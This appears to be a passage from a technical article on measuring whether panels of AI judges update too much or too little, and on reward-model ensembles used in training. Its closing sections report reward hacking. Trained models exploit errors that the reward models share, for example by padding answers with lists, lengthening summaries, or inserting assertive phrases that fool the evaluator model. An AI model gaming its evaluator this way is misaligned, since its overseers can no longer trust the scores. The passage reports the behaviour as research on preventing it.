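Reading noise varies widely with the task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran each of 29 comparisons 50 times on two small OpenAI models, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one. The most deterministic setting reduced the variation but didn't remove it. The test was hard because the two answers were deliberately close in quality. The order of the answers also changed at random between runs, so some of the variation may come from a preference for whichever answer came first.

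*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that even its most consistent judge on a set of chat questions, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score a sample of answers ten times and found less serious noise. The remaining uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the spread across all the models, but about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other.

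Operators can't use any of these figures to correct a coefficient, because the correction depends on the noise as a share of the variance of revisions. Each operator has to measure that share on their own panel.

### Running every judge twice

A human forecaster who has just given a forecast will remember it, so economists can't get a second independent answer to the same question. Software doesn't have this limitation. The operator can run each judge twice on exactly the same inputs, collecting a before score and an after score in run A and another pair in run B. The revision from run B then serves as an instrument for the revision from run A, meaning a second measurement that shares the judge's response to the evidence but not the first run's noise:

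coefficient = cov(error in A, revision in B) / cov(revision in A, revision in B)

The noise in run A is unrelated to the noise in run B, so it drops out of both covariances. With enough cases, the nine judges give these results:

| Method | Individual coefficient | Consensus coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One run, with reading noise | −0.25 | +0.58 |
| Run B as instrument for run A | 0 | +0.80 |
| One run, if there were no reading noise | 0 | +0.80 |

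The operator can also swap the two runs and average the two estimates, which uses the data more fully. Experimental economists worry about measurement error in repeated surveys for similar reasons. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed methods for dealing with it in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*. When they applied these methods to repeated surveys of Caltech students, the results of three classic experiments changed substantially.

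The method requires the two runs to have separate noise. If the provider stores the first reply and returns it again, run B is a copy of run A and the method corrects nothing. If judges can see the earlier score they are updating, run B should show them the earlier score from run B. The estimate also becomes unstable when revisions in the two runs are barely correlated, because the denominator is close to zero. In the example their correlation is 0.5, which is well above zero.

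Using run B as an instrument removes reading noise but leaves everything that repeats across runs, including persistent differences between judges. A judge that always mistakes a memory warning for a crash will do so in both runs. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) ran two small judges three times on each answer and measured their consistency separately from their agreement with people, because stable scores can be wrong.

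A less obvious limitation of the corrected coefficient is that it describes the judge's average answer over many runs. Suppose half of a judge's error in interpreting the log changes from run to run because the judge notices different lines each time. If the judge correctly allows for all of its error and uses a gain of one half, the corrected coefficient is +0.33, as though the judge underreacted. Its average answer does underreact, for the same reason that a panel's does. An operator should therefore report both the corrected and plain coefficients, and give more weight to the plain one if the working panel runs each judge only once.

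### Biases that rerunning does not remove

#### Lasting leniency or severity

Lasting leniency or severity in a judge raises the pooled slope, as lasting optimism does in a forecaster, and can hide overreaction.

Suppose judges use a gain of 0.75 when the correct gain is 0.5, so the true individual coefficient is −0.33. If half of them start one point too high and the other half one point too low, a regression with a single constant gives −0.11. Giving each judge its own constant, as in the procedure above, restores −0.33. If a judge is harsh only on programs in one language, the regression needs a separate constant for that judge on those programs, and enough of those programs to estimate it.

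Leniency is less of a problem for the consensus coefficient. If the average leniency is the same for every program, it changes only the constant in the consensus regression.

#### Noise common to the panel

Averaging can't remove reading noise that affects all the judges at once. For example, if the operator changes the wording of the prompt or the layout of the log between stages, the change might make some programs look better and others worse. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that an equivalent rewording changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases it tested.

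If the judges in the nine-judge example shared all their reading noise, the individual coefficient would still be −0.25, but the consensus coefficient would fall from +0.80 to about −0.04, making a very slow panel look about right. Keeping the wording fixed within each run prevents most of this error, because an effect present in both scores largely cancels out of the revision. Using a different but equivalent wording in run B lets the instrument remove much of what remains.

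Economists' statistical remedy for common influences suits AI panels badly. In *Augmented Information Rigidity Test*, McElroy and Sheng add the panel's average error and average revision to each individual regression to absorb whatever affects everyone. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, some of the ordinary individual coefficients were positive and others negative. Adding the averages made all 21 negative, between −0.26 and −0.56, which McElroy and Sheng interpret as widespread overreaction.

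The added averages also remove the true value, which is the same for every judge on a given case, leaving only the differences between judges. A judge that scores a program one point above the others has an error one point below theirs, so the slope is negative even if no judge overreacts. If judges disagree equally before and after the evidence, the slope is −0.5. For the nine perfectly rational judges with reading noise, it is −0.67. McElroy and Sheng's estimates are therefore weak evidence of overreaction, and an operator shouldn't use this regression to look for it.

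#### A reference judge with the same errors

When true values are hard to establish, an operator may use a stronger model's verdict instead. Random mistakes by this reference judge only make the coefficients less precise. Mistakes it shares with the panel are much worse, because they make the panel's wrong moves look right.

Suppose again that judges use a gain of 0.75 where one half would be right, but that half of the variance of their error comes from a misreading of the log that all nine share. These are the coefficients when the reference judge is fully taken in by the same misreading:

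| Standard of comparison | Individual coefficient | Consensus coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| Reference judge | 0 | +0.29 |

Both the members and the consensus actually overreact, but measured against the reference judge, the members look fine and the consensus looks slow. An operator who trusted these numbers would make the panel react even more strongly. Such distortions can be large. In McElroy and Sheng's simulations, when a strong common influence pushed errors and revisions in the same direction, the average individual slope was 0.46 and the average consensus slope was 0.98, although the true slope was zero.

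The operator can't detect this problem from the panel's scores alone, because judges also agree when they share a mistake. The operator needs at least a sample of cases with independently established answers, and should compare the coefficients on that sample with those from the reference judge. The same problem arises without a reference judge if the tests in the log also determine the true value.

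### When nobody knows the right answer

Many panels assess things that have no answer key, such as the quality of an argument. Two tests still work for these panels because they require only a record of how beliefs changed. Both rely on the fact that a Bayesian cannot predict the direction of their own next revision. Someone who is 70% sure and expects to be 80% sure tomorrow should already be 80% sure.

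#### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this principle into a regression of each change in belief on the belief before it:

change in belief = a + M × earlier belief + chance

The slope M is the Martingale Score, named after the martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is its current one. The score should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, the average change in a belief that starts at 80% is 3 percentage points higher than in one that starts at 50%.

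The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and three subjects: forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each step of a model's reasoning. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average score per step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the debates.

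Asking for critical thinking barely helped, lowering the average score across all the experiments from 0.075 with no special prompt to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were slightly negative and none differed significantly from zero. In forecasting, scores further from zero went with less accurate probabilities, which suggests that the measure detects a real weakness. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper decisions.

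These experiments tested how models reason without new outside evidence, so they do not show how judges respond to a test log. The same regression can include a log, but a single stage shows little about either failure. If judges start from sound beliefs, good and bad surprises balance on average, so a judge that exaggerates both equally scores zero, as does a consensus that takes in only half of what it should.

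A second stage with fresh evidence is more informative. A consensus that moved too little on the first log will tend to move further in the same direction on the second. If the nine rational judges, without reading noise, each get a second signal as precise as the first, every member has a Martingale Score of zero, but the consensus has a score of about +0.27. This difference is evidence that the consensus is slow, and an operator can find it without knowing any right answers. If the members have positive scores too, entrenchment could explain the result instead. If the later evidence shares a flaw with the earlier evidence, the consensus may be moving steadily towards a wrong answer.

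Noise in the readings lowers the Martingale Score, because a starting score that was high by chance tends to be followed by a fall. If the true starting beliefs have four times the variance of the noise, the noise alone produces a score of −0.2, enough to hide the entrenchment that He and colleagues measured. Repeated runs help here too, since the earlier belief from run B can serve as an instrumental variable for the earlier belief from run A.

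#### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares the movement in a person's beliefs with the fall in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

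For example, the earlier judge that started at 60% should go to about 82% after a pass, which happens 66% of the time, and to about 18% after a failure. Expected movement is 0.092, which equals the average fall in uncertainty, from 0.24 to 0.148. Movement is too high when a person keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain, and too low when they become certain with hardly any movement.

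Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. The excess was partly a personal trait, since forecasters who showed it in the first half of a year tended to show it again in the second. Random noise also adds movement, by twice its variance at each step. To explain the result, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a forecaster at 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly large for people. An AI operator can check the noise directly by running the judges again.

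In simulations, giving evidence 25% too much weight raised movement 27% above the expected level, and neglecting earlier evidence by a similar amount raised it 144% above. The test is therefore especially sensitive to judges that neglect earlier evidence. It can also detect faults in software. An algorithm that gave running odds on baseball games showed 7% too little movement.

A single stage can again mislead. Suppose the judge at 60% jumps to 95% after a pass and drops to 5% after a failure, overreacting in both cases. Its expected movement is 0.184 and its fall in uncertainty is 0.193, so it wrongly appears to have moved slightly too little. Adding the true answer as a final belief of 0% or 100% corrects this. Total movement is then 0.348, which is 45% more than the initial uncertainty of 0.24. Augenblick and Rabin added the outcomes to their forecasters' records in the same way.

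The test's main weakness for a consensus is that ignored evidence doesn't change the beliefs being tested. Someone who overlooks a signal has the same sequence of beliefs as a Bayesian who never received it, and so passes. A consensus that gives too little weight to one judge's discovery can also pass, until later evidence or the true answer moves it further. It then tends to show too little movement for the certainty it gains.

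Opposite errors can also cancel out. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair are a kind of consensus, and over whole sporting events their movement was within 5% of the fall in uncertainty. But prices overreacted early in the events and underreacted later. An operator should therefore make the comparison separately for each stage.

The test works for probabilities, but not for scores alone. A score that swings between 3 and 8 may be unreasonable or a fair response to very uncertain quality, and you can't tell which from the scores alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the comparison still holds for such estimates if each is reported with its variance. A panel that scores from 1 to 10 would have to ask its judges for the variance of each score too, or ask instead for the probability that the program is correct.

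## Slowness that comes from voting and averaging

A positive consensus coefficient shows that a panel moved too little, but not why. The members may have responded too weakly, or each may have had evidence the others lacked. The operator's rule for combining their outputs can also leave the consensus unchanged when those outputs change.

Suppose nine judges all score a program 8 out of 10. They then read a log that records a real crash, which warrants a score of 2. Only some notice the crash, and they lower their scores to 2. The table gives the consensus under four rules. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and the lowest score, and the majority vote passes a program if most judges score it 5 or more.

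| Judges that notice the crash | Majority vote | Median | Trimmed mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | Pass | 8 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 4 | Pass | 8 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 5 | Fail | 2 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 9 | Fail | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### Majority votes

If the nine judges start out unanimous, four can change their verdicts without changing the panel's, and a fifth change reverses it. A panel split five to four can flip when one judge in the majority changes its verdict.

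Each judge also applies a threshold to reach its own verdict. Suppose each judge passes a program if it puts the probability that the program is correct above 50%. If the log lowers that probability from 90% to 55% for every judge, the vote is still unanimous, even though the judges are now close to undecided.

Over many programs, a majority-vote panel's pass rate changes less than its members' rates when they are nearly unanimous, and more when they are almost evenly split. Suppose nine judges vote independently and each passes a certain kind of program 90% of the time. The panel then passes it 99.9% of the time. If a new flaw lowers each judge's rate to 80%, the panel still passes 98% of these programs, so a 10-point drop for each judge lowers the panel's rate by only about 2 points. By contrast, if each judge's rate falls from 60% to 40%, the panel's rate falls from 73% to 27%. Both effects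 are weaker when judges share mistakes, because the panel then behaves more like a single judge.

Some operators require unanimity. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studied committees of open-weight models that accept a database query only when every judge agrees, a rule suited to settings where safety comes first. Because one rejection is enough to block acceptance, such a committee reacts quickly to signs of a problem but slowly to signs of improvement. If a developer repairs a faulty program and each of nine judges independently has a 90% chance of recognising the repair, all nine will recognise it only 39% of the time.

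### Medians and trimmed means

The median is the middle score, so in the table it stays at 8 until the fifth judge detects the crash. It moves in smaller steps when the judges start from different scores. If nine judges all drop from 8 to 7, the median also drops to 7. A median is therefore slow mainly when only a minority of the judges have the evidence, which is likely when judges use different tools or run separate searches.

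The median's resistance to a single outlying score also protects a panel from a judge that mistakes a memory warning for a crash. The scores alone don't show whether a lone dissenter has noticed something the others missed or misread the evidence, so an operator who chooses the median is assuming that lone dissenters are usually wrong.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. If it leaves out one score at each end, the first judge's discovery has no effect on the result. When a second judge also drops to 2, the trimmed mean falls to 7.1 and the plain mean to 6.7. Trimming four scores from each end of a nine-judge panel leaves only the median.

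When judges report probabilities, these rules can also change faster than the mean. If seven judges move to 95% and two stay at 30%, the mean is 81% and the median is 95%.

### Mean scores

The mean score moves by the average of the judges' moves, so it adds no delay when all the judges move together, but it dilutes a discovery that only one judge makes. In the table, the first judge to notice the crash moves the mean by only 0.7 points, although the evidence warrants a move of 6. The earlier calculations of gain and effective votes all use the mean.

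Whole-number scales can also add delay. If the evidence warrants a move from 7 to 7.4 and the scoring form takes only whole numbers, nine judges who all start at 7 will all stay at 7.

### Mean probabilities

Averaging probabilities makes a panel slow even when every member is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 80% of the programs a member rates at 80% are correct. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, proved that the average of calibrated probabilities is underconfident, or too far from 0% or 100%, whenever the members differ.

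The reason is a matter of variances. Let p be a calibrated judge's probability and y the outcome, 1 for a correct program and 0 for a faulty one. Outcomes rise one for one with p, so the covariance of y and p equals the variance of p. For a panel, the covariance of y with the mean probability is the average of the members' variances. But the mean probability itself varies less than that, because differences between the members partly cancel. A line fitted to outcomes against the mean probability therefore has the slope

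slope = (average variance of the members' probabilities) / (variance of the mean probability)

This is above 1 unless the members always agree. If they all start from the same probability, subtracting 1 gives the consensus coefficient. For k judges whose revisions vary equally, with a correlation of c between any two,

consensus coefficient = k/(1 + (k − 1)c) − 1

With nine judges and a correlation between revisions (c) of 0.5, the coefficient is +0.80, the same as for the nine rational judges without reading noise. In the count of effective votes, c is instead the correlation between errors.

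The formula implies that the less alike the judges' revisions are, the more their average understates what they know together. This is awkward for anyone who picks judges for their variety. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* describes the same tendency in human forecasts. It proposes leaving out the forecasts with the lowest and highest means, which makes the combined forecast less spread out and better calibrated.

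#### Five judges at 90%

Real judges may exaggerate, and the direction of the panel's error then depends on what evidence they shared. Suppose five judges start at 50% and each sees a clue that is three times as likely if the program is correct as if it is faulty. A judge with only that clue should give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Each judge instead doubles its log-odds, which squares the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. The panel's average is therefore also 90%.

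Separate clues multiply the odds, so the right answer for the panel depends on how many different clues the five judges saw between them:

| Separate clues among the five judges | Right pooled answer | Average of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all saw the same one) | 75% | Too high |
| 2 | 90% | Right |
| 3 | 96.4% | Too low |
| 5 | 99.6% | Too low |

So the average of the same five outputs is an overreaction if the judges shared one clue, and moves too little if each had its own. Extremising, which moves an average further from its starting point, would bring the five-clue panel closer to the truth but take the one-clue panel further away. With two clues, the average is right only because the judges' exaggeration happens to make up for the evidence that averaging leaves out. Five of Kohli's judges had 1.96 effective votes on average, so a real panel could be close to the two-clue case, although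 that count comes from classification errors, not clues.

Clues can also conflict. If three separate clues favour the program and two equally strong ones count against it, the right answer is 75%. Three judges say 90% and two say 10%, so the mean is 58% and the median is 90%. The operator would find the panel too cautious using the mean and too confident using the median.

### Panels and crowds of language models

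Studies of language-model panels have mostly compared accuracy at a single moment, so they show how well a rule handles the members' mistakes but provide little evidence about delay.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual choice for a single judge. The panel decided by majority vote whether answers to factual questions were correct. The judges scored chat answers from 1 to 5, and the panel used the mean because the three scores often had no clear majority.

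On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.76 and GPT-4's was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two other sets, the panel scored 0.91 to GPT-4's 0.84 and 0.87 to GPT-4's 0.83. The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper. But much of the gap on the first set came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its agreement to 0.73.

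That panel also beat each of its own members on two of the three question sets. Kohli's larger and more recent panel was less accurate than its best judge on one set of problems, at 77.7% against 84.2%. When weaker judges make the same mistakes, they can outvote the best one.

#### A forecasting crowd

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked twelve models for the probabilities of 31 events between October 2023 and January 2024. The consensus, which was the median of all the forecasts on each question, had an average squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of a human crowd and 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The difference from the human crowd was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone had an error of 0.15, lower than the consensus, though with 31 questions this could be luck.

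Schoenegger and colleagues describe the combined forecast as overconfident. This does not contradict Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem, which concerns averages of calibrated forecasts, because most of these models were poorly calibrated. The researchers mainly found a bias towards yes, with an average forecast of 57% when only 45% of the events happened. Taking the mean or median does not remove a bias that most members share.

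#### Forecasting bots in 2026

Crowds of AI forecasters have improved much since then. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs seasonal tournaments for forecasting bots as part of the benchmark described in *FutureEval* (Metaculus, 2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

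Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome, so a 12-point deficit means the bots gave that outcome about 11% less probability, in relative terms. This is probably because the median of a very large team reflects the typical bot, which is much weaker than the top ten.

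People did slightly better against the bots in individual comparisons than in the team comparison. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the bots' near-tie as a team was partly due to combining them.

The tie does not show that the bots' consensus was quick. Metaculus takes the median of each team's probabilities on yes-or-no questions, which could delay both the people's forecasts and the bots'. The scores also compare forecasts at only one moment, so there are no revisions to test.

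### Old weights and a visible consensus

Operators add a delay when they weight judges by past accuracy instead of equally. Suppose one judge has 60% of the weight and two others have 20% each, and all three score a program 4 because it uses an unfamiliar command. The judges then see a test log in which the command works in the latest version of a software library. The two judges with less weight raise their scores to 9, but the first relies on its training and stays at 4. The weighted mean rises only to 6, whereas equal weights would give 7.3.

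The weights themselves adjust slowly. If an operator computes them from the last 200 programs, and a judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% when the library changes, its measured accuracy is still 87% after 20 new programs and 75% after 100. Using only the last 20 programs would reveal the change sooner, but an accuracy of 90% measured on 20 programs has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could determine how good judges rank against each other.

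Operators seem to lose little accuracy by weighting judges equally. Weighting judges by accuracy barely improved Kohli's panel, even when the method had access to the correct answers. A panel with one much stronger judge could gain more.

Showing judges the panel's previous consensus can also slow them. If that consensus is 8, a new log warrants a 4, and every judge weights the two numbers equally, the panel moves only to 6. If the operator repeats the round twice with the same log, showing the judges the latest consensus each time, the panel moves to 5 and then to 4.5. The old consensus contains no information about the new log, so judges who have read the log correctly have no reason to stay near it. This slows each judge as well as the panel, whereas scattered evidence slows only the panel.

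A second experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues tested how models respond to a visible consensus. GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave a forecast, saw the human crowd's median and forecast again. The average squared error fell from 0.17 to 0.14 for GPT-4 and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Claude 2. The models were right to change their forecasts, because the crowd had information they lacked. But averaging each model's first forecast with the crowd's median reduced the error further, to 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason to hide an outside opinion from judges and combine it with their scores afterwards.

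The models also changed their forecasts most when they were furthest from the crowd, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between distance and size of change. If judges respond to their own panel's consensus in the same way, that consensus will most affect whichever judge has just found something the others missed.

### Recomputing the consensus from stored scores

An operator can store every judge's output and recompute the consensus under another rule to separate the rule's delay from the judges' own delay. The judges' scores are the same in both calculations, so any difference comes from the rule.

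Suppose two panels of nine judges read a faulty program's log in three parts and estimate the probability that the program is correct. Each panel normally uses a majority vote.

| Log read so far | Panel A's judges | Panel A: vote, median, mean | Panel B's judges | Panel B: vote, median, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nine at 80% | Pass, 80%, 80% | Nine at 80% | Pass, 80%, 80% |
| First part | Three at 20%, six at 80% | Pass, 80%, 60% | Nine at 75% | Pass, 75%, 75% |
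| Two parts | Four at 20%, five at 80% | Pass, 80%, 53% | Nine at 70% | Pass, 70%, 70% |
| All three parts | Six at 20%, three at 80% | Fail, 20%, 40% | Nine at 60% | Pass, 60%, 60% |

Panel A's vote changes only after the third part, but its recomputed mean falls 20 points after the first, so an alarm set on the mean could have gone off two parts earlier. Panel B's mean and median are identical throughout, so a different average would not have helped. Either its members were slow to respond or the log was weak evidence. The individual coefficient, calculated over many programs, can help show which.

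With enough finished cases, the operator can run the consensus regression once for each rule. The individual coefficient is the same under every rule, so the operator only needs to compare the consensus coefficients. For a vote, the regression should use the share of judges that passed the program instead of the winning verdict. If the operator codes the winner as 100 or 0 and 80% of reversals are correct, each move of 100 points is followed by an average error of 20 points in the opposite direction. That looks like overreaction, even if the vote failed to move on most of the programs where it should have.

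A rule can have a lower consensus coefficient and still make larger errors. In the earlier panel of nine independent judges, with v = 1 and θ = 0.5, the coefficient is +0.20 for the mean and, if the noise is normally distributed, about +0.14 for the median. The median looks less slow because it is noisier, and its mean squared error is about 25% higher. Operators should therefore compare the size of the errors as well as the coefficients.

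Researchers have made similar comparisons on fixed inputs. Verga and colleagues recomputed their chat results with a majority vote that used the average when there was no majority, and the ranking of the models did not change. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, asked three models to estimate weights and prices from pictures, then computed the median and the mean of the same answers. The median did consistently better. Its advantage may be smaller for judges that score from 1 to 10, because that scale limits how far one bad answer can move the mean.

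Comparing these rules cannot reveal a delay that they all share. If five judges each hold a separate clue and all say 90%, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all 90%, and the operator needs the true values to see that the consensus should have been higher. Recomputing the consensus under another rule also fails when the judges could see the original one, because seeing a different number might have changed their scores. The operator then has to run the panel again with the consensus hidden.

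## Reward-model ensembles used in training

A slow consensus is a drawback when a panel only measures quality, but it can be useful when developers train a language model on the panel's scores. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, even when the scores are wrong. If a reward model scores long answers slightly too high, the language model learns to write longer answers, and a mistake that first affected a few answers comes to affect most of them. An ensemble of reward models makes such mistakes harder to exploit, because an answer that one member overrates may still get a low reward from the others.

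### Three combining rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn several rewards into one score:

mean score = average of the rewards

worst-case score = lowest of the rewards

penalised score = mean − w × variance of the rewards

The weight w sets how much disagreement counts against an answer. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 in some of their experiments.

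Suppose five reward models each give a language model's usual answer a reward of 1. During training, the language model writes a different kind of answer, and the rewards are 1.2, 3, 2.5, 3.2 and 1.1. The table also includes an answer whose five rewards fall by the same amounts as these rose.

| Rule | Usual answer | New answer | Change | Mirror-image answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2.2 | +1.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
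| Penalised, w = 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | +0.8 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1.1 | +0.1 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

The mean responds equally to good and bad news. The minimum rises by the smallest increase among the models but falls by the largest decrease, so it falls 22 times as far as it rises. The penalised score lies between the two. The same arithmetic applies if retraining changes all five models' rewards for a single answer.

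The variance penalty can also lower an answer's score when one model gives it a higher reward. If four models give a reward of 1 and the fifth raises its reward above 1, the penalised score rises at first. But once the fifth reward passes 3.5, the penalty exceeds the gain in the mean, and the answer scores worse than if all five rewards were 1. The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

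Taking the minimum reward across an ensemble makes sense only if the models' rewards share a zero point. Reward models learn only the differences between scores, so one model's rewards could all be 3 points lower than the others' without changing its preferences. The minimum could then come from that model every time. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by adding a training term that pulls the rewards for each pair of answers towards zero.

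### When slow credit is the purpose

Being cautious about disagreement is different from being slow about everything. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the trained model's answers become less like the starting model's. They call it a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two models' probabilities are. In the ideal solution, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

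starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Halving every reward therefore has the same effect as doubling β. A consensus that moved half as far as it should for every answer would only make training more conservative, and developers could compensate with a smaller penalty.

They can't compensate for the minimum or the penalised score in this way, because those rules change which answers rank highest. In the example, the mean ranks the new answer far above an ordinary answer that all five models score at 1.15, but the minimum gives the new answer 1.1 and so ranks it lower.

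Whether the low ranking is a fault depends on why the models disagree, which can't be determined from the five rewards alone. If the new answer is a correct program in an unfamiliar style, two of the models may have scored it low because they saw nothing like it in training. The ensemble then discourages a real improvement. The delay can also prolong itself, because the language model stops writing such programs, so people never compare them with others and the reward models don't learn their value. But if the answer exploits a mistake in the other three models, the two low rewards are the only warning.

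Giving a good answer too little reward leaves the language model roughly unchanged, but giving a bad answer too much reward makes such answers more common with every update. Cautious scoring therefore suits long training against fixed reward models, especially when nobody checks the results independently. It is much less suitable for a panel that decides whether a release has improved, because rejecting a good release also does harm. A team that uses one ensemble for both jobs can store the individual rewards, train on a cautious score and report the mean.

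### What ensembles achieved in 2023

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of human judges so that they would have a known standard of quality. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. All five used the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. In one set of experiments, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

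They then optimised against the ensemble in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to each prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, although these percentages depend on the reward scale's zero point, which is arbitrary.

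Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

Disagreement among the reward models helps to explain the difference between the rules. When Coste and colleagues trained a language model on the mean reward, using noisy labels, the variance among the five models' rewards grew about 2.5 times, which suggests that the language model was finding answers that only some of them overrated. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%.

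Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of simulated ones and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained the same type of model five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. Models of the same size trained for the same task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

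This allowed the researchers to compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. With the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, the chosen summaries of Reddit posts beat the starting model's summaries at these rates:

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Ensemble from five pretraining runs | 90% |

The ensemble's wins are based on scores from a larger reward model, which was trained on the same preferences and so may have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes. Ensembles also did better when a separate language model judged the answers, but its ratings showed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

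The choice of rule mattered less here than it did for Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summaries. One explanation is that caution helps most when ensemble members make large, independent mistakes, as small models trained on noisy labels would.

No rule for combining the models' scores prevented exploits that all the models rewarded, because even the minimum score is too high when all five overrate an answer. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers were lists. In the human comparison data, the share was about 8%, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than rejected ones. Training a model to write higher-quality summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the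 model to leave out numbers, since a summary with less information contains fewer errors.

### Mistakes that the whole ensemble shares

Later work has confirmed this limit with newer models and explained it mathematically. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator model would answer yes to "Is the answer correct?" When the trained model served as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. By then, the solutions were full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

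Using four evaluators, one of them the model under training, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, even though averaging logarithms is already a cautious rule. If three evaluators give 99% and one gives 1%, the ordinary mean is about 75%, but the average logarithm corresponds to only 31%. A single very low score could therefore have removed most of the reward, but the language model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

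#### How training magnifies an error

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect of a reward error from the ideal solution given above. An answer's probability contains the factor exp(error / β), so the effect of an error grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. If an answer's reward is one point too high, its probability relative to a correctly scored answer is 2.7 times what it should be when β is 1, and about 22,000 times when β is 0.1.

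They also proved that if the reward models are independent draws from the same training process, training on their mean approaches training on that process's average reward as the ensemble grows. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. A large ensemble therefore comes close to ideal training if the average reward is right, but averaging does not remove a bias that every model shares. If half of the one-point error above is shared, even an unlimited ensemble only cuts the factor at β = 0.1 from about 22,000 to 148.

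The theorem covers the mean and the mathematically best solution, which actual training may not reach. In the paper's experiments, which did not test ensembles, three common training methods fell well short of the theoretical limit, while best-of-n sampling came close to it.

#### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits evaluators' errors into a part they share and a part that differs between them. Averaging the scores reduces only the second part, and disagreement among the scores depends only on that part. The consensus can therefore be reliable when disagreement is high and unreliable when it is low.

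A short proof shows that scores alone cannot reveal shared error. For any set of scores, suppose that an answer's true quality is 3 points lower than previously thought and that every evaluator's error on it is 3 points higher. Every score stays the same, and so does any statistic computed from them. If five evaluators all give an answer 9, it may be worth 9, or it may be worth 6 and overrated by all of them, and only outside information can show which.

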